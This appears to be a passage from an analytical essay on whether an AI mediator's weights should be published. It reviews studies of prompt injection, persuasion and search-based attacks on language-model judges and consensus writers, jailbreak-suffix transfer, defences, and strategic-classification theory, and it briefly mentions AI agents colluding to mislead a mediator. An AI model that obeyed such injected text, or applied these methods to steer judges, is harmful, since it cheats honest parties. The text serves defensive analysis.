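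The white-box attackers' advantage was smaller against a language model. Casper and colleagues trained attackers to make GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, produce toxic text. The white-box attackers learned faster and were clearly ahead after 90,000 steps, but the black-box attackers had roughly caught up by 150,000 steps. The paper calls the improvement "only modest".

This experiment differs from mediation because the attackers changed GPT-2's activations directly instead of writing text. Even the "black-box" attackers could do this. The only difference was that white-box attackers could also read the activations before changing them. A participant who submits a report to an operator's machine can change the mediator's activations only through the words in the report.

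Participants could read the activations by running their own copy of the published weights, but they would need to give it the same input as the operator's copy. In football both sides see the same pitch, whereas in mediation a participant would have to know or guess what the other parties had written. Faster learning is also less valuable to someone who can practise without a query limit than it would be to an attacker who had to pay for each attempt.

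Experiments on judge models could help to settle how much the weights help an attacker, but they would need to include a comparison with an attacker who can query the judge many times without seeing inside it. Maloyan and colleagues compared their attacks only with random, shuffled and handwritten text, and the first version of JudgeDeceiver also lacks this comparison. These results show that a search using gradients beats one simple sentence, but some of that advantage may come from the search itself rather than from the gradients. This would fit with tests by Nurlanov and colleagues and by Hofer and colleagues, in which random token replacements did about as well as gradient-guided ones or better.

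### What carries over to mediation

Most of the language models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026. An operator could publish a much more capable mediator, which might be harder to steer. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which prompt injection succeeded 50–68% of the time on average against open models and 27–44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But greater ability doesn't guarantee robustness. In another study they cover, judges including GPT-4o often accepted answers that contained only a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Solution". Larger models were more prone to this because they tended to solve the problem themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given. KataGo also lost to Go programs that amateurs can beat, even though it was far better at the game than any human.

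The success rates of attacks on judges also don't measure how much a participant would gain. JudgeDeceiver raised a poor answer's chances from 1% to 97%, a gain of 96 percentage points. A party in an evenly balanced dispute already has a 50% chance, so steering text that raised this to 95% would gain only 45 points, although such text would probably be easier to find. When a mediator divides something up instead of picking a winner, a participant can benefit from a slight shift in the recommendation, which an experiment that counts changed verdicts would miss.

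Even a fairly low success rate could make a mediator not worth having for the other participant. In the Chicken example, driver 2 would rather have no mediator if driver 1's steering text works more than one time in nine (about 11%). Maloyan and colleagues' verdict and reasoning attacks would both exceed this rate if they worked as well on a mediator, but their handwritten instruction would not. A participant with the weights can also test the text on each case in advance and use it only when it is likely to work.

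The effect of several parties attacking at once is harder to predict. JudgeDeceiver's rivals were ordinary answers with no steering text, and KataGo's opponents never competed with another attacker. Steering text that works against honest reports might fail against a report that also contains steering text. A party could include such reports among its simulated rivals, but the other parties could do the same. The drop from 98% to 79% when JudgeDeceiver faced one more rival than it had prepared for suggests that wrong assumptions about the other parties can make an attack less effective.

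In Go, one side also wins and the other loses, so an attacker has no reason to hold back. A party to a mediation may need to hold back to keep the others from leaving. The parties can also refuse a recommendation they think is unfair, whereas a judge's verdict takes effect whether or not the losing side accepts it.

A direct test would give several people or AI agents private goals and have a published mediator advise them. Researchers could vary the number of attackers and compare those who have the weights with those limited to a fixed number of queries. They would need to measure what each party ends up with, including the honest ones, and how often parties reject the advice or stop using the mediator.

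## Attacks that work without the weights

If a mediator's weights are closed, participants can't compute gradients or run private trials. But they still write the reports, so they can try to manipulate the mediator by writing persuasive or instruction-like text by hand, improving a text through repeated queries to the mediator, or developing one on an open model and hoping it also works on the closed one.

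### Injected text in consensus statements

The study closest to mediation appears in Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Gudiño-Rosero and three co-authors tested whether one participant could change the statement that a language model writes on behalf of a group.

The opinions came from the 2023 UK experiment in which Tessler and colleagues tried out the Habermas Machine. That experiment had 1,034 participants, who wrote short opinions on public policy in groups of about five. Gudiño-Rosero kept the 301 questions that began with "Should", such as whether Scotland should become independent, and set aside 62 of them for testing. Each test overwrote one participant's opinion with an attack written in advance, using one of five strategies:

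| Strategy | What the injected text does |
|---|---|
| Imperative order | Tells the model to drop its task and argue for a position |
| Impossibility of agreement | Tells the model to report that no consensus is possible |
| False authority | Cites invented endorsements from experts |
| Misleading statistics | Cites invented polls or data |
| Emotional appeal | Warns of terrible consequences if the model carries on with its task |

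Some attacks supported the policy and others criticised it. Some told the model to ignore its instructions, while others began with a fake finished answer and then gave a new instruction. The attacks targeted seven fairly small language models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 Nano. They used neither the weights nor any feedback from earlier attempts.

#### The majority rule

Deciding whether an attack worked requires knowing what the statement should have concluded. The study used a classifier to label every opinion as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing or ambiguous. The correct statement agreed if at least half of the opinions agreed, and disagreed if at least half disagreed. It was ambiguous if exactly half agreed and half disagreed, or if neither side reached half. For example, if two people out of four agree and the other two are unsure, the statement should agree.

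The models often broke this rule even without an attack. LLaMA 3.1 8B broke it 63% of the time and GPT-4.1 Nano 56%. The Habermas Machine's own statements also broke it 56% of the time, though this isn't necessarily a fault, because the machine is meant to find common ground rather than report the majority view.

Gudiño-Rosero therefore analysed only cases where the model's original statement had followed the rule. This left about 35,500 pairs of statements, each with one statement generated with an attack and one without. The misalignment rate is the share of pairs in which the two statements took different positions. It includes changes the attacker didn't want.

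#### Which groups were most vulnerable

Statements that were ambiguous before the attack were the easiest to change in all seven models, which is a problem for mediation in close disputes. Attacks that supported the policy turned 79% of the ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of those that had disagreed. Attacks that criticised the policy turned 49% of the ambiguous statements into disagreement, compared with 35% of those that had agreed.

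Orders to the model and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false authority or invented statistics. Claiming that agreement is impossible would suit a party who gains from deadlock, such as a tenant who can stay in a flat until the dispute ends.

In nearly all the models, attacks worked better when they argued for positions held by right-wing unionist parties than when they argued for those of left-wing pro-independence parties. The reason isn't clear, but the two groups take positions on different sets of questions, which might explain some of the gap.

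These rates don't show how much more an attack achieves than an ordinary opinion would. Suppose three of five people agree with a policy and two disagree. If an attack overwrites one of the agreeing opinions, the other four are evenly split, so the statement might change just because an agreeing opinion is missing. Replacing that opinion with an honest disagreement would have reversed the majority.

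The wording must have had some effect, though. Under supportive attacks, 79% of ambiguous statements turned into agreement. Under critical attacks, 49% turned into disagreement, so at most 51% could have turned into agreement. The direction of the attack therefore changed the rate of agreement by at least 28 percentage points.

The study also tests only the step in which the Habermas Machine drafts a statement. A draft that one participant hijacked might still lose the vote between drafts, unless the same text also misled the model that predicts the participants' rankings.

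#### The defence and its remaining failures

Gudiño-Rosero then built a three-layer defence for LLaMA 3.1 8B. A detector, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, reads each opinion separately and replaces suspected attacks with a note that the opinion has been deleted. A second model turns each remaining opinion into a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a few bullet points, so the model that writes the statement never receives the participant's own words. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the statement-writing model to list every participant's position and count the positions before it writes. The rewards are for using the right format, matching the majority, and staying close in meaning to the statement the model would have written without the attack.

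| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and reinforcement learning | 20.2% |
| The same, with a calculator tool instead of reinforcement learning | 29.6% |

The detector flagged 99.3% of the attacks and none of the genuine opinions, yet it lowered the misalignment rate by only about ten points. Most of the remaining misalignment can't have come from the attackers' wording, because the writing model no longer received it. A likelier cause is that LLaMA was already bad at following the majority. The study had selected the 37% of cases where LLaMA got the majority right, but it probably got some of those right by luck, and almost any change to the prompt could have changed its answer in those cases. This would also explain why the biggest improvement came from teaching the model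 to count.

The full defence still fails fairly often. Between 27% and 29% of statements that should have expressed disagreement became ambiguous, and 21% of ambiguous statements turned into agreement when the attacker had argued for the opposite. With no attack, the defended and undefended models produced statements with different positions about 15% of the time. Training excluded groups whose correct statement was ambiguous because including them made the rewards unstable, but these groups most needed protection.

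The near-perfect detection rate also applies only to handwritten attacks of the kinds in the table. Gudiño-Rosero expects attackers to study any published detector and write text that gets past it. The summarising step is meant to use a private model, or one picked at random from a large pool, to make that step harder to target.

The defence works because a group's opinions have a majority, which gives the model a definite answer to protect. A dispute between two parties has no majority. The operator could still use the detector and the structured opinions, but those layers helped less.

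### Persuasion without instructions

A participant can also try to persuade the mediator without giving it orders. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions of mathematics problems and asked 14 language models to score them from 0 to 5. The sentences didn't change the mathematics, so any rise in the score was undeserved.

They tried seven techniques. They appealed to consistency by telling the judge that it had approved of similar reasoning before, and to reciprocity by asking it to reward the writer's effort. They also tried flattery, pity, claims that an expert agreed, claims that most people agreed, and an appeal to the judge's identity as a logical model.

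The effects were real but small. Among the four judges with the most detailed results, the largest rise from a single technique was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Reciprocity raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, but pity did so in only 7. Combining two techniques had a larger effect, raising the scores Qwen 2.5 14B gave by as much as 10.6%.

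GPT-4o was harder to persuade. The scores it gave rose by at most 4.2%, and they fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set. Telling it that most people agreed with the solution lowered the score every time, by up to 6.5%. A participant who can't test the text in advance could therefore easily make their own position worse.

When Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions instead of scoring one, the best technique raised a solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. The other solution's win rate barely changed, so nearly all the gain came from ties. A six-point gain would be too small to make driver 2 in the Chicken example prefer having no mediator, which would take a gain of one in nine, or about 11 points.

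Warning the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make it more susceptible, because it repeated the persuasive language in its justification. But reasoning helped in the consensus study, because the model had been trained to work through a specific count.

Manipulation is harder to define in a dispute than in mathematics. Hardship doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it may well affect how quickly someone should repay a debt. A mediator that ignored every appeal to pity would therefore miss relevant facts.

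### Searching by repeated queries

Participants who can query a closed mediator can use its responses to improve their text. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, did this to automatic annotators, which are language models that compare chatbots' answers to produce public rankings. They entered a fake chatbot that gave the same irrelevant response to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 questions, the same version of GPT-4 was both its opponent and the annotator.

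Persuasive responses written by ChatGPT won less than 1% of the time. The researchers then wrote a response by hand that imitated the layout of the annotator's form, which confused the annotator about which text to compare. This response had no real content, but its win rate was 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for answer length and 59.5% without it.

Adding a prefix raised the adjusted rate to 86.5%. A random search found the prefix by trying changes and keeping those that made the annotator more likely to choose the response. The search took 384 steps and used ten practice questions from a different collection, so it needed at least 3,840 queries. That is far fewer than the 256,000 evaluations in a standard run of greedy coordinate gradient, partly because the handwritten response was a good starting point.

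The search mattered more with other annotators. The handwritten response won only 2.9% of the time with Llama-3-8B as the annotator and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. After a longer search of 8,192 steps, the win rate was about 95% with both. These models have open weights, but the search used only their outputs.

Keeping the exact wording of the annotator's form secret didn't help much. When Zheng and colleagues searched using four paraphrased versions, the text they found still won 92.1% of the time on the real form with Llama-3-8B as the annotator. But the search relied on the probabilities the annotator gave to each possible winner. An operator who reveals only the recommendation makes such a search harder, because most small changes to a report won't change the recommendation.

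A language model can also do the searching, and it needs far fewer attempts. In the rewriting method that Hofer and colleagues tried on AI agents, GPT-5 wrote the drafts and another model scored them. Each run tested at most about 100 drafts. Against Qwen3-4B, text designed to work across many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time with this method and 24.1% with greedy coordinate gradient, which used the model's weights.

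Success depended heavily on the quality of the attacking model. The same success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% when GPT-5-mini wrote the injections. Attacking models sometimes refused to help, and a few wrote the injection but warned the target not to trust it.

The target model mattered even more. Against GPT-5, the best of these attacks succeeded only 4.7% of the time, although at least one of four attempts worked for 30% of the tasks. Commands that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first try but largely failed on GPT-5. The texts that did work fitted in with what the user had asked the agent to do. A party to a dispute might find it easier to write such texts than the attackers did, since arguing for a particular outcome is already part of a party's role.

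### Transfer from a substitute model

A participant who can't query the mediator often enough to find an attack can search for one on an open model and then submit it to the closed mediator. In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that suffixes built on open models could also make closed chatbots such as GPT-3.5 answer harmful requests. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina et al., 2024) reports that short phrases found using one small model also raised the scores given by other judge models. Later research gives a better idea of when such attacks transfer.

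Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, built 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested each suffix on the other requests. Their explanation uses a model's refusal direction *v*, which is the average of its internal activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If *a* is the activation for a request alone and *a*′ the activation for the request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

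$$\langle a, v \rangle - \langle a', v \rangle,$$

where each bracket measures how far the activation points in the refusal direction.

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests, and the size of the push was the strongest predictor of success for three of the four models. For the fourth, Vicuna, the strength with which the request itself pointed towards refusal mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original made little difference.

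Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred fairly well to Qwen 2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, but suffixes built on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found something similar with a different kind of attack. The prompts that transferred best to closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from Llama 3.1 8B. The paper attributes this to the search having to find stronger prompts when the model is more resistant. A participant choosing a substitute for a closed mediator might do better with one that is hard to steer.

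Jailbreaks may transfer between models better than steering text would, because models that have learned to refuse harmful requests share a behaviour that an attacker can suppress. There is no obvious reason why two models should have a similar internal direction for favouring the landlord over the tenant, although they may well both tend to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Hofer and colleagues' experiments on agents tested whether attacks transfer between models outside jailbreaking. They took text that greedy coordinate gradient had generated using Qwen3-4B, kept the cases where it had worked at least some of the time, and tried it unchanged on seven other models.

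| Target | Text built for one task | Text built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The text kept much of its effect on Qwen models up to about 60 times larger, but mostly failed on other companies' models. So an operator who runs an unmodified open model behind a closed interface gets little protection from secrecy if participants can guess the model or even just its family.

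Fine-tuning the model may help. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes built on the original model largely stopped working after it was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. But a participant could still build a suffix on the original model and then refine it with a few queries to the mediator.

### Open and closed models under the same attacks

Attackers often do worse against closed models, but closed models also tend to be larger and to have had more safety training. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 16 attacks, none of which used the weights, on six models that the researchers could only query and five small models whose weights they had. The test used 100 harmful requests, so it measured jailbreaking and not steering.

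| Share of requests | Six query-only models | Five open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer before any attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Became harmful because of the attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Stopped being harmful because of the attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The last row equals the first plus the second minus the third, apart from rounding. In that row, the open models score about ten points worse than the query-only models because they were already answering many harmful requests. The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups, and the difference is within the margin of error. The open models would have scored even worse if the attacks hadn't often disguised a request so thoroughly that a small model couldn't understand it.

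Hong and colleagues do not attribute the gap to access, because the groups also differ in size, training and how their providers run them. The differences within the query-only group are much larger than the gap between the groups. Under attack, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers 4.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 49.2%. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, but the researchers used it through an online service.

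A better way to isolate the effect of access is to keep the models the same and change what the attacker can use. On the five open models, the researchers also ran four attacks that used the weights. These produced new harmful answers for 22.5% of requests on average, only slightly more than the 21.2% from attacks that needed only queries.

An attacker would choose the best attack, though, rather than an average one. On four of the five models, the most successful attack that used the weights beat the most successful one that didn't by between 1 and 11 percentage points. On the fifth, Qwen3-8B, it did 19 points worse. The weights therefore seem to give a modest advantage that varies between models, at least for jailbreaking with these methods and budgets. The attacks that used the weights also averaged about 59 calls per request, compared with two to four for most of the others.

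### What closing the weights changes

The operator of a closed mediator can limit queries, log them and charge for them. How much these measures help depends on the attack. The table assumes a limit of 100 queries a day and a fee of $1 per query.

| Attack | Queries needed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten text, as in the consensus study | None | None | None |
| Rewriting by a language model, as in Hofer and colleagues | About 100 | 1 day | $100 |
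| Random search from a good starting point, as in Zheng and colleagues against GPT-4 | At least 3,840 | 5 weeks | $3,840 |
| Random search from a poor starting point, as in Zheng and colleagues against Llama-3 | At least 65,536 | 1.8 years | $65,536 |

These limits would stop most people from running the long searches, but they wouldn't stop people from writing manipulative text themselves, and they would do little to stop a language model that rewrites its drafts. Two companies arguing over a large contract could easily afford even the longest search, though they might not have 1.8 years to wait. Participants could also get around a daily limit by opening several accounts or sharing text that had already worked.

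Logs are most useful against random search, which leaves thousands of nearly identical reports. A hundred drafts by a language model would be harder to recognise as an attack, because an honest participant might also try several ways of explaining the same case. The operator could prevent this by refusing practice queries, so that participants could test their text only in real disputes, but then honest participants could not try out the mediator before relying on it.

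## Does hiding the decision rule help?

Keeping a mediator's weights private makes manipulation harder, but it also stops honest participants from finding out what the mediator responds to. The most developed theory of this trade-off comes from research on strategic classification, which studies what happens when a decision-maker sets a rule for accepting or rejecting people and those people can spend effort or money to change their features and get a better decision. The usual example is a bank deciding on loans, where an applicant might open extra credit cards to raise their credit score without becoming any more likely to repay.

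In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, approval is worth 1 to an applicant and refusal −1. An applicant whom the rule would refuse therefore makes the lowest-cost change that would get them approved, as long as it costs less than 2. The bank knows these costs and publishes the rule that will make the fewest mistakes once applicants have responded. The rule doesn't have to meet the honesty constraint, because it can be accurate even if creditworthy applicants exaggerate too.

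### The price of transparency

The argument for hiding a decision rule is that people can't game a rule they don't know. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, give the example of a school that knows the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do. If the school announces that it will use this number in admissions, parents will buy books.

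In their model, each person has a true quality *X* and wants the decision-maker to believe that it is *X* + Θ, where Θ is a bias. The decision-maker sorts people into *k* categories and tries to minimise the average squared error. The price of transparency is this error under a public rule divided by the error under a hidden one:

$$\text{PoT} = \frac{D_R + D_k(\sigma_{\hat X}^2)}{D_k(\sigma_X^2)}.$$

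Here $D_R$ is the error that remains because reports mix quality with bias, and $D_k(\sigma^2)$ is the error from sorting a quantity with variance σ² into *k* categories. The top line uses the variance of the decision-maker's best estimate of quality, and the bottom line uses the variance of quality itself.

Suppose quality and bias are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Then $D_R$ is 0.276 and the estimate has variance 0.724. The price of transparency is about 3.1 with four categories and about 8.7 with eight. More categories remove most of the error that arises when reports are truthful, but not the error caused by bias.

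Akyol and colleagues calculate the denominator by assuming that everyone tells the truth when they don't know the rule. The price of transparency therefore can't be less than 1, so their model can't show that hiding a rule does harm. They also assume that the decision-maker knows, statistically, how people distort their reports.

### The price of opacity

In practice, people try to work out hidden rules. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a project in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the country's secret SCHUFA credit score. They define the price of opacity as

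$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f),$$

where *f* is the rule, *f̂* is what people think the rule is, and err(*f*, *g*) is the share of people that *f* misjudges when they change their features as if the rule were *g*. If the price is positive, the decision-maker would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

Suppose that applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that those with at least 50 will repay a loan. Anyone can inflate their score by up to 20 points. A bank that expects this publishes a threshold of 70. Applicants with true scores between 50 and 70 inflate their scores to 70 and get a loan. Those below 50 can't reach 70, so they don't try, and the bank makes no mistakes.

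Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants think it is 65. Those with true scores between 45 and 65 inflate them to 65, which isn't enough. Those between 65 and 70 do nothing, because they think they already qualify. The bank refuses everyone between 50 and 70, all of whom would have repaid. It misjudges 20% of applicants, although only 5% have true scores between the guessed threshold and the real one. If applicants guessed 69, the bank would misjudge just as many, because an applicant who falls one point short still gets no loan.

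The table shows the share of applicants the bank misjudges. It includes a second bank that ignores manipulation and sets its threshold at 50.

| Threshold | Applicants know it | They think it is 5 lower | They think it is 5 higher | Nobody changes their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

A bank that prepared for manipulation does worse if it hides its threshold, while an unprepared bank does better. The price of opacity applies to the first case, where a firm builds a rule to withstand people who know it and then hides it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm could learn a good hidden rule if it knew exactly how people would misread it. Usually it has to guess, whereas a firm that publishes its rule knows what people are responding to.

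#### When the price is positive

Let *E* be the group of people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to the real rule or to their estimate. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in *E* would gain approval under the published rule and loses it under the hidden one. The price of opacity is positive if

$$P(E) > 2\,\text{err}(f, f).$$

This is because refusing someone in *E* is a mistake if they deserved approval and corrects a mistake if they didn't. The corrections can't outnumber the mistakes the published rule would have made, which affect a share err(*f*, *f*) of applicants. So if *E* is more than twice err(*f*, *f*), the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections. With the threshold of 70 and a guess of 65, *E* is 20% of applicants and err(*f*, *f*) is zero, so the condition holds.

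This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The loss can be negative. For example, it is −20 percentage points when the threshold is 50 and the guess is 45.

#### Experiments with simulated applicants

Ghalme and colleagues first tested this with normally distributed scores. Each simulated person estimated the rule from *m* examples of other people's features and outcomes. With very few examples, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points. It levelled off at about 30 points once people had around 100 examples, even though their estimates were almost perfect by then. This fits the loan example, in which a slight underestimate does as much damage as a larger one.

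They then used 20,222 real loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as the amount they asked for and how much of their card limit they used. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 points with 4,096 examples. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have been approved under a published rule were rejected under the hidden one.

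Prosper's data also included social connections, so the researchers could simulate people learning from their friends' results. One woman would have got a loan with her real features, but only one of the people she learned from had got one. She changed her features unnecessarily and was refused. Hiding the rule therefore did more harm to people with few useful connections.

### Learning a rule from one applicant at a time

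A decision-maker may have to learn a rule while people are already responding to it. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) describes the changes people can make to their features as a graph. Each point is a set of features, and a line joins two points if a person can move between them. The decision-maker sees only the features people end up with. An adversary chooses who applies, so the results describe the worst case.

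Let Δ be the largest number of lines from any one point. In the worst case, a decision-maker who doesn't randomise makes at least Δ − 1 mistakes, even if one of the candidate rules is perfect. If Δ is 100 and there are about 100 candidate rules, that is at least 99 mistakes. If nobody manipulated, a simple method would find the perfect rule after six or seven mistakes.

Choosing rules at random can help, but it matters when people learn the result. If applicants know only the probabilities when they respond, the decision-maker can make at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule would. If the decision-maker draws a rule and shows it to the applicant first, the number of extra mistakes over *T* applicants is at most of the order of

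$$T^{2/3}\,(\ln |H|)^{1/3},$$

where |*H*| is the number of candidate rules and the adversary has fixed the order of applicants in advance. For a million applicants and 1,000 rules, this is about 19,000, or 2% of applicants, leaving out a constant factor.

Announcing which rule was drawn makes applicants' behaviour easier to interpret. If the decision-maker occasionally draws a rule that approves everyone, and announces it, applicants have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees their true ones. Applicants who know only the probabilities make the same changes whichever rule is drawn.

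This doesn't apply to the draw in Chicken, which has to stay secret for the drivers to follow the advice they're given. An operator could therefore reveal which version of a mediator it has drawn, but not the mediator's private recommendations.

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model people who know past decision rules but not the current one, as when universities publish last year's admission scores. These people respond to a weighted average of the past rules. The latest rule has the most weight, and each earlier one has γ times the weight of the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

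Let *k*_out be the most sets of features that one person can move to, and *k*_in the most starting points from which people can reach the same set. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case number of mistakes is

$$k_{\text{out}} \cdot d \;\text{ if the rule is public}, \qquad \text{and at most}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, k_{\text{in}}\, k_{\text{out}} \cdot d \;\text{ if it is hidden},$$

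where *d* measures how hard the candidate rules are to learn. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. A decision-maker who corrects a bad rule then has to keep the new one for seven rounds before it makes up more than half of what people respond to. Shao and colleagues prove that an increase by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable in some cases, and an increase by a factor of *k*_in in others.

These results assume that one of the candidate rules is perfect and that the decision-maker doesn't randomise. The factor *k*_in also appears with a public rule if people who have no chance of approval sometimes change their features anyway, because the decision-maker then has more trouble telling what their original features were. Hiding the rule makes such changes more likely, but the worst case assumes that they happen in the most damaging way possible.

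### A field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans take out small loans through apps that assess borrowers by how they use their phones. The lenders keep their rules secret, but *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report of a fraudster who spent several months working out one lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Companies often retrain their models to keep up with manipulation, but in simulations for an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), retraining sometimes took a long time to settle on a stable rule, or never did.

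Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

In some weeks the app paid people the same whatever they did, and in others it rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the results to estimate how costly each behaviour was to change. In their model, changing a behaviour by *x* costs ½*cx*², so someone who earns β for each unit changes it by β/*c*. The estimates in Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix imply that, if paid one cent for each, a typical person would send about 29 extra texts a week but make only two extra calls. The researchers then built "strategy-robust" rules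 that took these responses into account.

In the last part of the experiment, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard or a robust decision rule. Everyone knew what the app was guessing, but only some people also saw the rule's formula in words, with sliders that calculated their payment. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

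Showing people the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and of the robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points). Making the rules robust to manipulation therefore removed more than half of the loss from transparency, but hiding the rule still seems to have helped.

The Nairobi results may look different from Ghalme and colleagues' because the people who didn't see the formula had very little to learn from. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody faced a hidden rule after seeing the formula for the same characteristic. A lender that operates for years can't keep its customers this uninformed. The predictions were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

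A robust rule seems to be only slightly less accurate than a standard one if the operator keeps the rule secret. For income, the researchers' model predicted a typical error of $3.58 with a hidden robust rule and $3.57 with a hidden standard one. With published rules, it predicted $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for the standard one. An operator who isn't sure that a rule will stay secret would therefore be better off with the robust one.

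### Programs that know something about each other

Transparency can also change how participants treat one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied eight programs that play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. One of the programs, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

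With full transparency, each program can identify the program it is facing. Two copies of DupocBot then cooperate, and neither owner can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other DupocBot would defect in return.

Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a signal about its opponent's identity. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed. A program cooperated if it assigned a probability of at least α to its opponent being one it would be willing to cooperate with.

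When α was 0.8 and signals were based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs spread. This happened at a transparency of 0.14 when α was 0.5, and required full transparency when α was 1.

A signal has to reveal something about how a program will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the pure equilibria lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. For example, a program could cooperate on every input the opponent can test and defect on the rest. Participants who can only query a closed mediator have a similar problem, because its answers to their test cases may not show how it will treat the real case.

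Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a model of collusion because they are concerned about AI agents whose job is to check one another. In mediation, cooperation between the parties is often the aim, but two AI agents that could read each other's code might also cooperate to mislead the mediator at a third party's expense.

The programs are far simpler than neural networks, and some results depend on an unsolved question about proof length. If the answer differs from what the main analysis assumes, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

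### Applying the theory to steering text

Strategic classification usually assumes a limit on how far people can change their features. Steering text may take a lot of computing to find, but adding it to a report takes almost no effort. In the loan example, suppose applicants could inflate their scores by 100 points instead of 20. Everyone could then reach any threshold the bank published, so the bank would approve them all and be wrong about half. It would do better to hide a threshold of 50, provided that applicants couldn't find or guess it.

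The online results don't help much here either. If participants can submit any 20-token statement, *k*_in and *k*_out are both about 10⁹⁴, so the limits on mistakes are too high to be useful whether the rule is public or hidden.

An operator would also struggle to anticipate the manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues could pay people to change a few dozen behaviours and measure the response, but nobody can do this for every possible text. After the operator publishes the weights, a new search method could make steering text much easier to find. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) considers decision-makers who have to commit to one rule without knowing what changes will cost people, and notes that earlier research either assumed people's responses were known or allowed repeated attempts. An operator who publishes weights is in a similar position, because participants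 can keep studying their copies.

Preparing for manipulation can also be unfair to honest participants. The bank with a threshold of 70 depends on creditworthy applicants inflating their scores. A mediator that discounted every report in case it contained steering text would penalise participants who hadn't added any.

The case for publishing is stronger when participants need to know which facts matter. A tenant who doesn't know what a mediator considers might leave out a decisive document, or make an argument that backfires, as appeals to majority opinion did with GPT-4o in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. But the operator could help the tenant by publishing a list of relevant facts instead of the weights.

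Published weights are also less useful to most people than the short formula and sliders in the Kenyan experiment. In the Prosper simulations, hiding the rule favoured well-connected people. Publishing a mediator's weights might instead favour people who can afford a long search.

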